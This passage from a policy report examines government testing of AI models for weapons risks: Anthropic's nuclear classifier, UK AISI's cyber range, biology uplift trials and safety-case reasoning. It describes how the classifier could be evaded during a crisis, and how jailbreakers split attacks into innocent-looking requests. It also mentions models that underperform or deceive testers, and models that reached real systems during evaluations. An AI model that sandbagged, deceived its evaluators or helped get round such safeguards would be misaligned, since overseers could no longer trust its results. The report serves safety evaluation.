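| 0.001% | 100 | about 1 in 2 | 300,000 |

For about half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be around 0.001%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 300,000 prompts, which the NNSA is not going to check by hand, so it can realistically be measured only on real traffic.

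The illustration may be too pessimistic, because it applies the same rate to every conversation. Most people ask Claude about things like computer code or their tax returns, and the classifier is much less likely to flag those questions by mistake than questions about reactor fuel. If only 10,000 of the 10 million conversations concerned nuclear matters and all the false alarms came from those, a false-alarm rate of 3.7% would produce about 370 false flags, which a small team could read. The reviewers' workload therefore depends heavily on how many people discuss nuclear subjects with Claude. Anthropic has not published that number, but it says such conversations are rare.

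### Real traffic

When Anthropic announced the classifier, the company was running it as an experimental safeguard on an unspecified percentage of Claude traffic. The classifier can flag only the conversations it screens. If it screened a tenth of all conversations, it would catch only nine or ten of the 100 harmful ones in the illustration.

The classifier soon raised false alarms. It flagged conversations that were only about the news during what Anthropic called "recent events in the Middle East", presumably the Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Such errors are predictable when a test is built from clear examples. Anthropic acknowledged that real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic data captures poorly.

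The company addressed the problem with a second step called hierarchical summarisation, in which a system reviews many flagged conversations together. Sudden questions about uranium enrichment may look suspicious when one person asks them, but not when a thousand people do so on the day of an air strike. In the illustration, a second step that cleared 99% of the false flags and mistakenly cleared 5% of the true ones would leave a manageable total of about 100 false flags and 90 true ones. Someone with bad intentions could still avoid detection by asking their questions during a crisis, when the system treats a surge in nuclear questions as normal.

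Anthropic said that the classifier performed well on real traffic but gave no detection or false-alarm rate. In its one example of a success, the classifier flagged prompts from some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were routinely attacking Claude with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know that the company had deployed the classifier. This was a fairer test than the synthetic one because the red-teamers could not have adapted their prompts to the classifier. But they were not trying to evade it, as a real weapons programme would. Anthropic did not report catching an outsider who was seeking help with a weapon.

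Flags alone do not give a detection rate, because they exclude the harmful conversations that the classifier missed. Reviewers could estimate the rate by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, but if only one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, they could read thousands without finding any. It would be more practical for the NNSA to write realistic attacks regularly and slip them into the traffic, as Anthropic's red-teamers did by accident.

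### The critics and the replies

Wired magazine asked outside experts about the classifier in October 2025. Heidy Khlaaf considers the classifier moot if Claude never learned any nuclear secrets. She also questioned what the NNSA's red-teaming could have shown. If the agency probed a model that had no sensitive training data, she argued, a reassuring result would be better evidence that the data was missing than that the questions were thorough. She thought a classifier built on that result and on common nuclear knowledge would be quite insufficient.

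An Anthropic spokesperson replied that much of the company's safety work, including the classifier, is meant to deal with future risks before they arrive. Smith, speaking for the NNSA, said that its expertise in nuclear and radiological security put it in a unique position to help deploy protective tools. That explains why the NNSA should advise Anthropic, but it doesn't show whether the questions were thorough.

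Khlaaf has a point about the red-teaming, which began with models that were weak by today's standards. But the NNSA's weapons scientists already knew which subjects are sensitive and did not have to learn this from Claude. A classifier meant to detect people trying to develop a weapon can also be useful when the model is no help to them. Her objection works better against any claim that the classifier shows Claude to be dangerous or safe, since it shows neither.

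Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, was more sympathetic. He told Wired that he did not find current models very worrying in most cases, but that it was prudent to prepare because nobody knew what models would be able to do in five years. He complained that Anthropic had said too little about the risks it had in mind. Classification also means that outsiders have to trust whoever decides what the classifier looks for. This seems the stronger criticism, and the NNSA and Anthropic could partly address it without revealing secrets, for example by saying whether they were mainly worried about terrorists or states, and how many benign prompts they had tested.

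Anthropic and the NNSA could also explain why they found it acceptable to miss 5.2% of harmful conversations. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that deciding how much harm from AI is tolerable requires democratic deliberation, and point out that early risk analyses of nuclear systems established the thresholds by which engineers still judge safety-critical systems. They were writing about AI in general, four months before the classifier was announced. For the classifier, a company and a weapons agency settled the matter between themselves, and they may not have set a threshold at all, since the published accounts mention none.

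Khlaaf also told Wired that she was uneasy about giving largely unregulated companies access to sensitive nuclear information. The classifier is a poor example of that danger because Anthropic received only a list that the NNSA had prepared for sharing. The concern applies more directly to companies that train or run models on the nuclear industry's own documents. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) treats the use of generative AI in licensing nuclear plants as a proliferation risk.

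### Whether other developers followed

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In its announcement, the company called the project a "blueprint" for any developer to follow with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Anthropic told Wired that the list of indicators is controlled but not classified, so engineers at other companies could work with it too.

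More than a year later, no other developer appears to have said publicly that it uses the classifier or has built its own version from the NNSA's list. Some may have done so quietly, since companies have good reason not to tell attackers which filters they run. But developers have little incentive to adopt it. OpenAI and xAI have reported, in different ways, that they do not measure nuclear capabilities, and a company that does not measure them has no results of its own showing that it needs a nuclear filter. Developers of open-weight models could not enforce one anyway, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. Without wider adoption, Anthropic's classifier can achieve only a limited amount, because a person whose account Anthropic closes can move to another model.

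Anthropic's later safety documents give little information about the classifier's role in its defences. The November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 names CAISI and UK AISI as the outside bodies that tested the model before release. Their work covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and that part of the card does not mention the NNSA. The risk summary in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological misuse, which include real-time classifiers, controls on who may be exempt from them, rewards for people who find flaws and measures against theft of the weights. It has no corresponding list for nuclear weapons, so it is unclear from the summary whether the nuclear classifier is still running or whether it now covers all of Claude's traffic.

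The partnership has been less secure since the Trump administration fell out with Anthropic. In December 2025, the Department of Energy and Anthropic announced a multi-year agreement that, according to the company, could affect work at all 17 national laboratories. At the end of February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. An NNSA spokesperson said the department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all uses of its technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

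In late August, about when the phase-out was due to end, a federal district judge found the government's actions against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The following month, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel Pentagon designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. The outcome of the Department of Energy's review does not seem to be public.

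The dispute would not have shut down the classifier, because Anthropic runs it and uses it to monitor its own users. The dispute could still leave the classifier outdated, because NNSA staff need access to new Claude models to see what has changed. Without their help, Anthropic would have to keep using an indicator list drawn up for the models of 2024 and 2025.

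## Cyber, biological and chemical testing by security agencies

When a model is tested on its knowledge of nuclear weapons, even its score can be secret. Hacking is easier to test in public because checking whether a model has broken into a network doesn't require a security clearance. A government can simulate a company's network, let a model attack it and publish the score, as UK AISI did in December 2026. In biology, most of the relevant knowledge is published in journals, and the harder question is whether a beginner could do the laboratory work with a model's help. More of the relevant knowledge is secret in chemistry than in biology, but far less than in nuclear weapon design.

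### What agencies keep secret about hacking

Secrets about hacking tend to be specific and short-lived. An intelligence agency can use an unpatched software flaw to enter many of the computers that run the software, but the flaw loses most of its value once the software's maker fixes it. A weapon design from 1960, by contrast, could still help someone build a bomb. Agencies also hide which foreign networks they are trying to enter and how good they are at it.

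A test that used a real unpatched flaw would have to stay secret at least until the flaw was fixed. Anthropic and OpenAI were similarly cautious in December 2026, when they announced weaknesses in internet cryptography without naming the algorithms. Intelligence agencies also sometimes keep flaws secret for their own use. If a model finds a new flaw during an NSA test, the agency has to choose between warning the software's maker and keeping the flaw secret so it can get into other countries' computers.

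The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023, mainly to protect American AI systems from foreign theft and attack. President Biden's 2024 memorandum also put the center in charge of the agency's classified hacking tests. It is unclear whether the center also runs the classified benchmark that President Trump's 2026 order calls for.

UK AISI runs the British tests with advice from GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations defend their networks. People with access to classified information can therefore influence tests that contain no classified information.

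### The Zero Energy test

UK AISI tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work through on its own. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That range imitated a small, weakly defended company, and the testers had deliberately left a way in.

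The institute then spent five months on Zero Energy, a harder range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has stronger security and no planted attack route. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute tested three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards switched off.

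| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The figure in most headlines, 5 hours 18 minutes at a cost of about $50, came from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months some reports compare with those five hours were spent building the network, not attacking it. A useful human baseline would be the time and money a team of professional hackers needed to get through the same range.

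UK AISI misconfigured the network, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models had no login details, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the models move through a network than of how well they get into one from outside. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

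The network had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer weaknesses to exploit. The institute sensibly kept internet access off throughout, because models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

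UK AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models might do more with better tools or on a harder range. That is reasonable for their ability in these conditions, but the result is not a floor for attacks on real companies, where the models would often have to start outside the network and might face people trying to stop them.

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% on this range, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. But the institute tested only one network, so more successful runs on it would not show what share of real companies the model could break into.

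### How much an open test can show

The institute says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber security, the highest level in the company's framework. According to OpenAI, a model can reach that level in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
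- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

An open test on an imaginary company, such as Zero Energy, can support the rating, but it cannot show how many real power stations or banks are exposed. Testing that thoroughly would produce working attacks on important real systems, which no responsible tester would publish before the owners had fixed the weaknesses.

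Another open test gave a less alarming result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model consistently exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened", and UK AISI's setup error may also have helped the model. Irregular's scores suggest that the model may also be weak at evasion, which means getting past defences unnoticed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of Irregular's simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evasion score barely changed, from 51% to 52%. Such a weakness would have mattered much less in Zero Energy, which had nobody for the models to hide from.

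The NSA could run more demanding tests. It could copy a real military network, use its own detection tools and have its own hackers try the same task. It also has a better idea than anyone outside government of what foreign intelligence services can already do, and so of how much a $168 attack would add to their abilities. For criminals with little skill, the open test is nearly enough to judge this, because most of them could not break into a network like Zero Energy however much they spent.

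Secrecy also keeps developers from training a model on the test questions, even by accident. But models can still outgrow a secret test. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported in July that models were outgrowing the public hacking benchmarks. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". If models outgrew the NSA's classified benchmark, outsiders might not hear of it.

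Because the result was public, it also reached the organisations that could act on it, whereas a classified finding could have reached only a few of them. On the day UK AISI published, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences, and its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It is less clear how urgent the warning is. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the NSA and GCHQ, said in June that frontier AI could transform hacking and defence within months, but Martin wrote in September that nobody had yet observed a matching rise in attacks.

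### Biology and the Los Alamos study

Much of the science behind biological weapons is in the open literature, and an attacker can start from organisms found in nature. The secrets are mostly about people and defences. Intelligence agencies may know which groups have tried to make a weapon and where they failed. Health and defence officials know which agents their sensors would miss or their vaccines would not stop, and publishing that information would help an attacker choose an agent.

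The Department of Homeland Security reviewed AI's chemical and biological risks in a report for President Biden. It finished the report in April 2024 and released it in June, after apparent suggestions from presidential advisers, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. The department warned that wide access to AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by making attacks easier to plan and carry out, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024) reported that the report covered the types of AI that could worsen biological or chemical threats and proposed ways to oversee their training, release and use. The department analyzed risk and policy but did not determine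 how much a particular model would help a particular person.

On 10 July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a planned experiment with Los Alamos to test whether GPT-4o, using its voice and vision features, could help both experts and novices with harmless laboratory tasks that stood in for more dangerous ones. OpenAI pointed out that written answers cannot fully capture laboratory skill, since describing a procedure is much easier than performing it.

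*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the small study that resulted. Ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience tried to make common bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. The team had dropped voice and video because volunteers found them distracting. The earlier model had also repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their equipment did not have. The published study did not include the experts who were part of the original plan.

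Three of the five people with o1 completed the task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. If o1 made no difference, chance would give the o1 group a lead at least as large as the first about 26% of the time, and at least as large as the second 50% of the time. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

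Los Alamos National Laboratory's July 2025 summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research*, said the findings showed ways AI can raise novices' skills. The full paper in December more cautiously called the results consistent with uplift. The paper is most useful for its advice on method. Most of the volunteers without o1 eventually succeeded, so the task left little room for a model to improve their results. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can do without AI and dividing it into segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next.

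They also argue that such studies should focus on how a model helps rather than seek statistical significance, because people vary too much and large enough groups are impractical. But a much larger trial had already taken place that summer.

### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, and the staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

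The participants used safe materials to attempt five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers decided in advance that the main result would be the share of participants who completed the three central tasks.

| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Success in growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |

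Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close. In the cell-growing task, people with models succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62).

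The models therefore probably helped a little, and the trial gives good reason to doubt that they helped enormously. It was much worse at detecting effects between those extremes. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the work turned out far harder than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. This is a problem for the advice from Los Alamos, because if almost nobody succeeds without a model, a test of final success is informative only when the model helps a lot. Otherwise, researchers have to rely on the intermediate steps.

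Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. Many may not have known how to use a model well. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model.

Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the result as a snapshot of mid-2025 in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and wants researchers to repeat such experiments. The models of December 2026 are far more capable, so the result is weak evidence of the danger now. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case even for 2025, partly because better tools built around a model could make it more helpful.

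### What a cleared evaluator could add

An evaluator with a security clearance could help most by choosing better tasks. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate steps into one project. Someone who had read the intelligence on real attempts might know where most groups fail. If they fail at one of those stages, a model that was only good at laboratory instructions would matter less than the trial suggests. If they fail mostly at the laboratory work, even a factor of 1.4 would be worrying.

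The evaluator could also compare a model's advice with known gaps in defences. A model that steered users towards an agent that current sensors miss would be more dangerous than one that gave equally competent help with an agent they detect. A biologist without clearance might grade both models the same because they might not know which agents the sensors miss.

A security clearance would not help with sample size or with how quickly models improve. The novices might not need clearances if their tasks were harmless and only the reasons for choosing them were secret, but with 153 participants the tasks would soon become known. An attentive outsider could then work out which steps the government considers difficult. Hong and colleagues worked more openly, with an advisory board that included national security experts. The board advised on the design, considered the risks of publishing and approved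 publication. Governments could lend cleared staff to such boards, although the staff could not always explain their objections.

Secret biological tests can also cause diplomatic problems. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of biological weapons, and a foreign government might suspect that a closed laboratory studying how to make them with AI was developing them. In his 2024 memorandum, Biden told the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute to plan classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks, and to consider how to keep others from mistaking the tests for weapons work. The memorandum is no longer in force, and the plan does not appear to be public.

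CAISI's May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments, but no agency appears to have confirmed completing a classified test of a model's biological or chemical abilities. The public evidence doesn't show whether officials have run several such tests or none.

### Chemistry and the four dangers compared

Industrial chemists without clearances can judge much of what a model says about making a toxic substance, because legitimate industry commonly uses the same reactions and equipment. They are less able to judge answers about military agents, such as how to keep one stable in storage or whether it would get through a gas mask, because some of that knowledge comes from old weapons programmes or current defence research. An evaluator could therefore do most of the testing outside classified settings and send a smaller set of questions to government chemists. In Britain, those chemists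 would probably come from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which already works with UK AISI.

How much governments publish does not closely match how much they need to keep secret. UK AISI has released detailed results on hacking, a subject that involves many secrets, but governments have published little about testing in chemistry, where much more could be open.

| Danger | Main secrets | Government testers | Public results |
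|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Weapon designs, correct answers and sometimes grades; much less for radiological devices | The NNSA and its laboratories | Figures for Anthropic's classifier, but no scores from the NNSA's tests of models |
| Cyber | Unpatched flaws, targets and the agencies' own abilities | The NSA, CAISI, and UK AISI with advice from the NCSC | Detailed results from UK AISI; no scores from the NSA's benchmark |
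| Biological | Intelligence on would-be attackers and gaps in defences | CAISI, UK AISI and some national laboratories | The Los Alamos pilot; larger trials come from outside government |
| Chemical | Details of military agents, limits of protective equipment, and intelligence | CAISI and UK AISI, with help from defence scientists | The 2024 Homeland Security analysis and brief accounts in developers' safety reports |

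## What secret test results add to the review of a safety case

So few results of classified tests are public that it is easier to work out what they could add to a safety case than to observe what they have added. Suppose a developer wants to release a model and makes three claims about nuclear weapons:

1. The model cannot give anyone meaningful help in building one.
2. If it can, its safeguards stop users from getting that help.
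3. If someone gets past the safeguards, the company will notice and cut them off in time.

Safety researchers call the first claim an inability argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes safety cases based on inability from those based on control measures such as safeguards. A developer that could prove inability would not need the other two claims. Developers were relying mainly on inability arguments in late 2024, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024).

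### Testing the three claims

A classified test bears most directly on the first claim and can refute it quickly. If a cleared scientist watches the model solve a problem that has delayed real weapons programmes, the developer can no longer say that the model lacks the ability.

Supporting the claim takes much more work. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with hacking, sets out the steps. The developer turns a threat model into tasks that stand in for real attacks and measures how well the model does on them. The developer must then explain why the results are sufficient evidence that the model can't carry out the attacks. A reviewer who hears only that a model passed a classified test gets the conclusion without the reasoning behind it, because the threat model and the tasks are secret.

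An inability argument can also be circular. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes this in a checklist of possible flaws and gives the example of an evaluation whose designers assumed that AI lacked the ability in question. A nuclear test written in 2024 could easily have this flaw. If its designers assumed that a model could only answer questions, they would not have included tasks that take days of independent work, and a model capable of such work might pass.

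A model may score low even when it has the relevant knowledge. For some of its biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards, and even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic's engineers could investigate why, but a laboratory testing without their help might record a refusal as a lack of knowledge. A model could also hide its ability on purpose. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, works through a safety case that covers both weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Combining the two makes sense because a model that deceived its testers would undermine the claim about its weapons capabilities.

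People without clearances can gather most of the evidence for the second claim, since anyone can see whether a model refuses. For its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI used widely available jailbreaks (techniques for getting round safeguards) to test models' protections against weapons and hacking misuse. Several frontier models did not meet the group's minimal standard, which is enough to weaken the second claim for those models.

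Testers with security clearances become useful when safeguards let some harmful help through. Contractors from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Claude Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards and got no complete working attack from the model alone. But in four sessions they obtained one by splitting the job into innocent-looking requests and getting a weaker model to supply the critical steps. They could confirm that the attacks worked by running them. Because nobody can test a nuclear weapon design that way, a weapons scientist would have to judge whether a set of harmless-looking answers, taken together, would help someone build a weapon.

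Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring hacking jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. If developers scored nuclear jailbreaks this way, an uncleared tester could judge how widely a jailbreak worked and how easy it was to find, but judging how far it took a user beyond existing tools would require someone who knew how useful the answers were.

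The third claim depends on the company's logs, its reviewers and how fast they act. A test in a closed laboratory reveals almost nothing about these. Officials can still help improve detection, as the NNSA did with its list of indicators for Anthropic's classifier.

These tests do not cover every danger. A model might act against its developer's wishes even without a malicious user, and its score on weapon questions is not evidence of whether it would. Other failures happen only after release, when thieves copy the weights or users find new jailbreaks. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 12 June the government had imposed export controls because researchers at Amazon had found a way round the model's safeguards.

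### What cleared testers contribute

Cleared testers can offer correct answers, realistic threat models, knowledge of what adversaries can already do, and independence from the developer. Only some of this has to stay secret.

The correct answers are the hardest to share because even a grade can reveal them. Officials can pass on only a less detailed version, such as the NNSA's list of indicators.

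Threat models are easier to share. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum ran workshops with a disarmament centre in Vienna. Because weapon science is secret, the participants instead studied the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities, according to the Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). They thought AI might help an attacker piece together public information about a site, plan an attack or deceive the staff.

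The Forum believes nuclear security experts can describe credible scenarios without revealing sensitive details. But it concedes that companies without realistic information about threats and weaknesses struggle to trace paths to harm, design tests and set thresholds. A developer can probably learn from an unclassified scenario what kind of attacker to worry about, but it won't learn which weakness at a particular site the model must not help an attacker find.

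Knowledge about adversaries usually comes from secret sources, but officials can sometimes share their conclusions. They could ask the developer to give one stage more weight in its tests without explaining why, though the developer would have to trust them. Past failures are also an imperfect guide to what adversaries could do with AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) proposes a dedicated organisation within the NNSA's laboratories to develop AI for their own work, and suggests that the same capability could support evaluations of how adversaries will use AI.

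Testing can be independent without being secret, as FAR.AI's was. A reviewer has good reason to want independent results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic ran most of its tests of the models itself and hired the contractors who attacked the safeguards. But secrecy makes independent results less valuable, because the reviewer cannot check how careful the tester was.

### How much a pass should reassure a regulator

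The following figures are invented. Suppose that 10% of models at a certain level would give serious uplift towards a weapon, and that a classified test wrongly fails 10% of the harmless ones. The share of dangerous models that the test catches is its sensitivity. For 1,000 models, a sensitive test and a weak one would give these results:

| | Test catches 80% of dangerous models | Test catches 40% of dangerous models |
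|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models (100) | 80 fail, 20 pass | 40 fail, 60 pass |
| Harmless models (900) | 90 fail, 810 pass | 90 fail, 810 pass |
| Chance of serious uplift after a pass | 20 in 830, or 2.4% | 60 in 870, or 6.9% |
| Chance of serious uplift after a fail | 80 in 170, or 47% | 40 in 130, or 31% |

In general, if *p* is the chance of serious uplift before the test, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

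P(uplift after a pass) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

A pass on the sensitive test cuts the chance of serious uplift by about three quarters, while a pass on the weak test cuts it by less than a third. In either case, the developer could truthfully write that its model had passed a classified government evaluation. A regulator who didn't know which test was used, and thought the two equally likely, would put the chance at about 4.7%. The right figure would be half that if the test was the sensitive one, and nearly 50% higher if it was the weak one.

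How much a pass reassures also depends on how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test. If half of all models at a higher level of ability were dangerous, one that passed the sensitive test would still have an 18% chance of providing serious uplift. The same test therefore gives less reassurance as models improve, even if it catches dangerous ones just as well.

Even with the sensitive test, slightly more than half of the models that fail are harmless, so a fail does not prove danger. Delaying some harmless models may be justified when the danger is a nuclear weapon, but the developer can also respond to a fail by relying more on its safeguards. On these figures, serious uplift is about 20 times as likely after a fail as after a pass, so the safeguards would have to fail about a twentieth as often to bring the remaining risk down to that of a model that had passed.

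Sensitivity is hard to measure because testers have few models they know to be dangerous. They could train copies of a model on classified material and check whether colleagues caught them. But if the colleagues caught 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity would still run from about 44% to 97%. The copies might also be easier to catch than a model that had worked out the secrets itself, because they would have learned them directly. Even so, a regulator needs the test's verdict and at least a rough range for its sensitivity, with an explanation of how testers estimated it. Sharing that range would reveal very little about weapons.

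### How developers use government results

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not specify how much weight a government finding carries. According to the text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), risk assessment is based on OpenAI's own research and, "where appropriate", includes feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government and its partners.

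Anthropic likewise says that outside evaluators' input contributes to its risk judgements and launch decisions, without saying how much. In June 2026 it promised designated government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. The partners would also get the safeguards to test, and would work alongside Anthropic's technical staff. These promises are useful, and testing the safeguards early would let officials examine the second claim as well as the first. But Anthropic did not promise to hold back a model that did badly in the partners' tests.

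When *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* appeared in January 2025, no AI company had published a comprehensive safety case, so there was little for a classified test result to contribute to. Anthropic now regularly publishes risk reports that come close to a safety case, explaining how its models' capabilities, its threat models and its protections fit together. Still, no published safety case seems to rely on a classified test result to support a major claim.

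### Whether a test has changed a release

Nobody has publicly identified a model whose release changed because of a classified test. The best evidence that this has happened is VandeHei's report of rejected models, which does not name them. VandeHei also reports that officials asked companies to pause research that might help break encryption. The request came after the companies themselves had warned of unexpectedly fast progress, and it is unclear whether all of them complied.

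More is known about three cases from the summer of 2026, all of which concerned hacking. The first was the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The export controls barred foreigners from using the models, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government acted on Amazon's findings, not on a test of its own. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same software flaws, which would mean the jailbreak gave users nothing new. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and its testing may have contributed to that decision.

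The second case was GPT-5.6, which two White House offices asked OpenAI in late June to launch only to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had made such a request before a release. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved it. About 20 partners got access, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to the delay but objected to making such a process "the long-term default".

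CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

This is the clearest public sign that government testing has affected a release. But it is unclear which changes, if any, came from test results, or whether any of the testing was classified. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) also quotes a White House official who denied having cleared the model, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". A public report from CAISI might have clarified some of this, but officials had told the centre to pause such reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI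 Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

In the third case, OpenAI acted on its own tests. It slowed the development of Astra in August because it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities, and told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). There is no public sign that a test for nuclear risks, classified or not, has ever delayed a model.

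### Whether developers could do without classified tests

Even if only cleared people can grade a weapon design, a sceptic could argue that the grade is unnecessary because a developer can simply assume its model is dangerous. Anthropic already does something like this in biology. It has conservatively treated recent models as able to help people make known weapons, and says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the necessary protections are already in place. If developers did the same for nuclear weapons, the safety case would no longer need its first claim, and people can mostly test the other two in the open.

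The sceptic can also point out that nuclear material is hard to get. For that reason, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that it may be better to focus on securing nuclear sites than on what AI models can do.

But a company that assumes the worst will also block harmless requests. Anthropic set Fable 5's hacking safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the classifier it added after the Amazon report blocked even more. A company that was equally cautious about nuclear physics would turn away reactor engineers and medical physicists. To block less, it would have to know which answers are dangerous, and some of that knowledge is secret for weapon design. For a model that the company runs on its own servers, a classified test may therefore be most useful as a guide to what the safeguards should block.

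The safety case for an open-weight model rests entirely on the model's inability to cause serious harm, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot see what they do. Assuming the worst about its capabilities would therefore leave the developer with no safety case. If the model does well on public nuclear tests, only people with clearances can tell whether the claim of inability still holds. The White House's voluntary testing programme leaves out open-weight models, even though classified results would matter most for them.

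## How findings reach developers and civilian regulators

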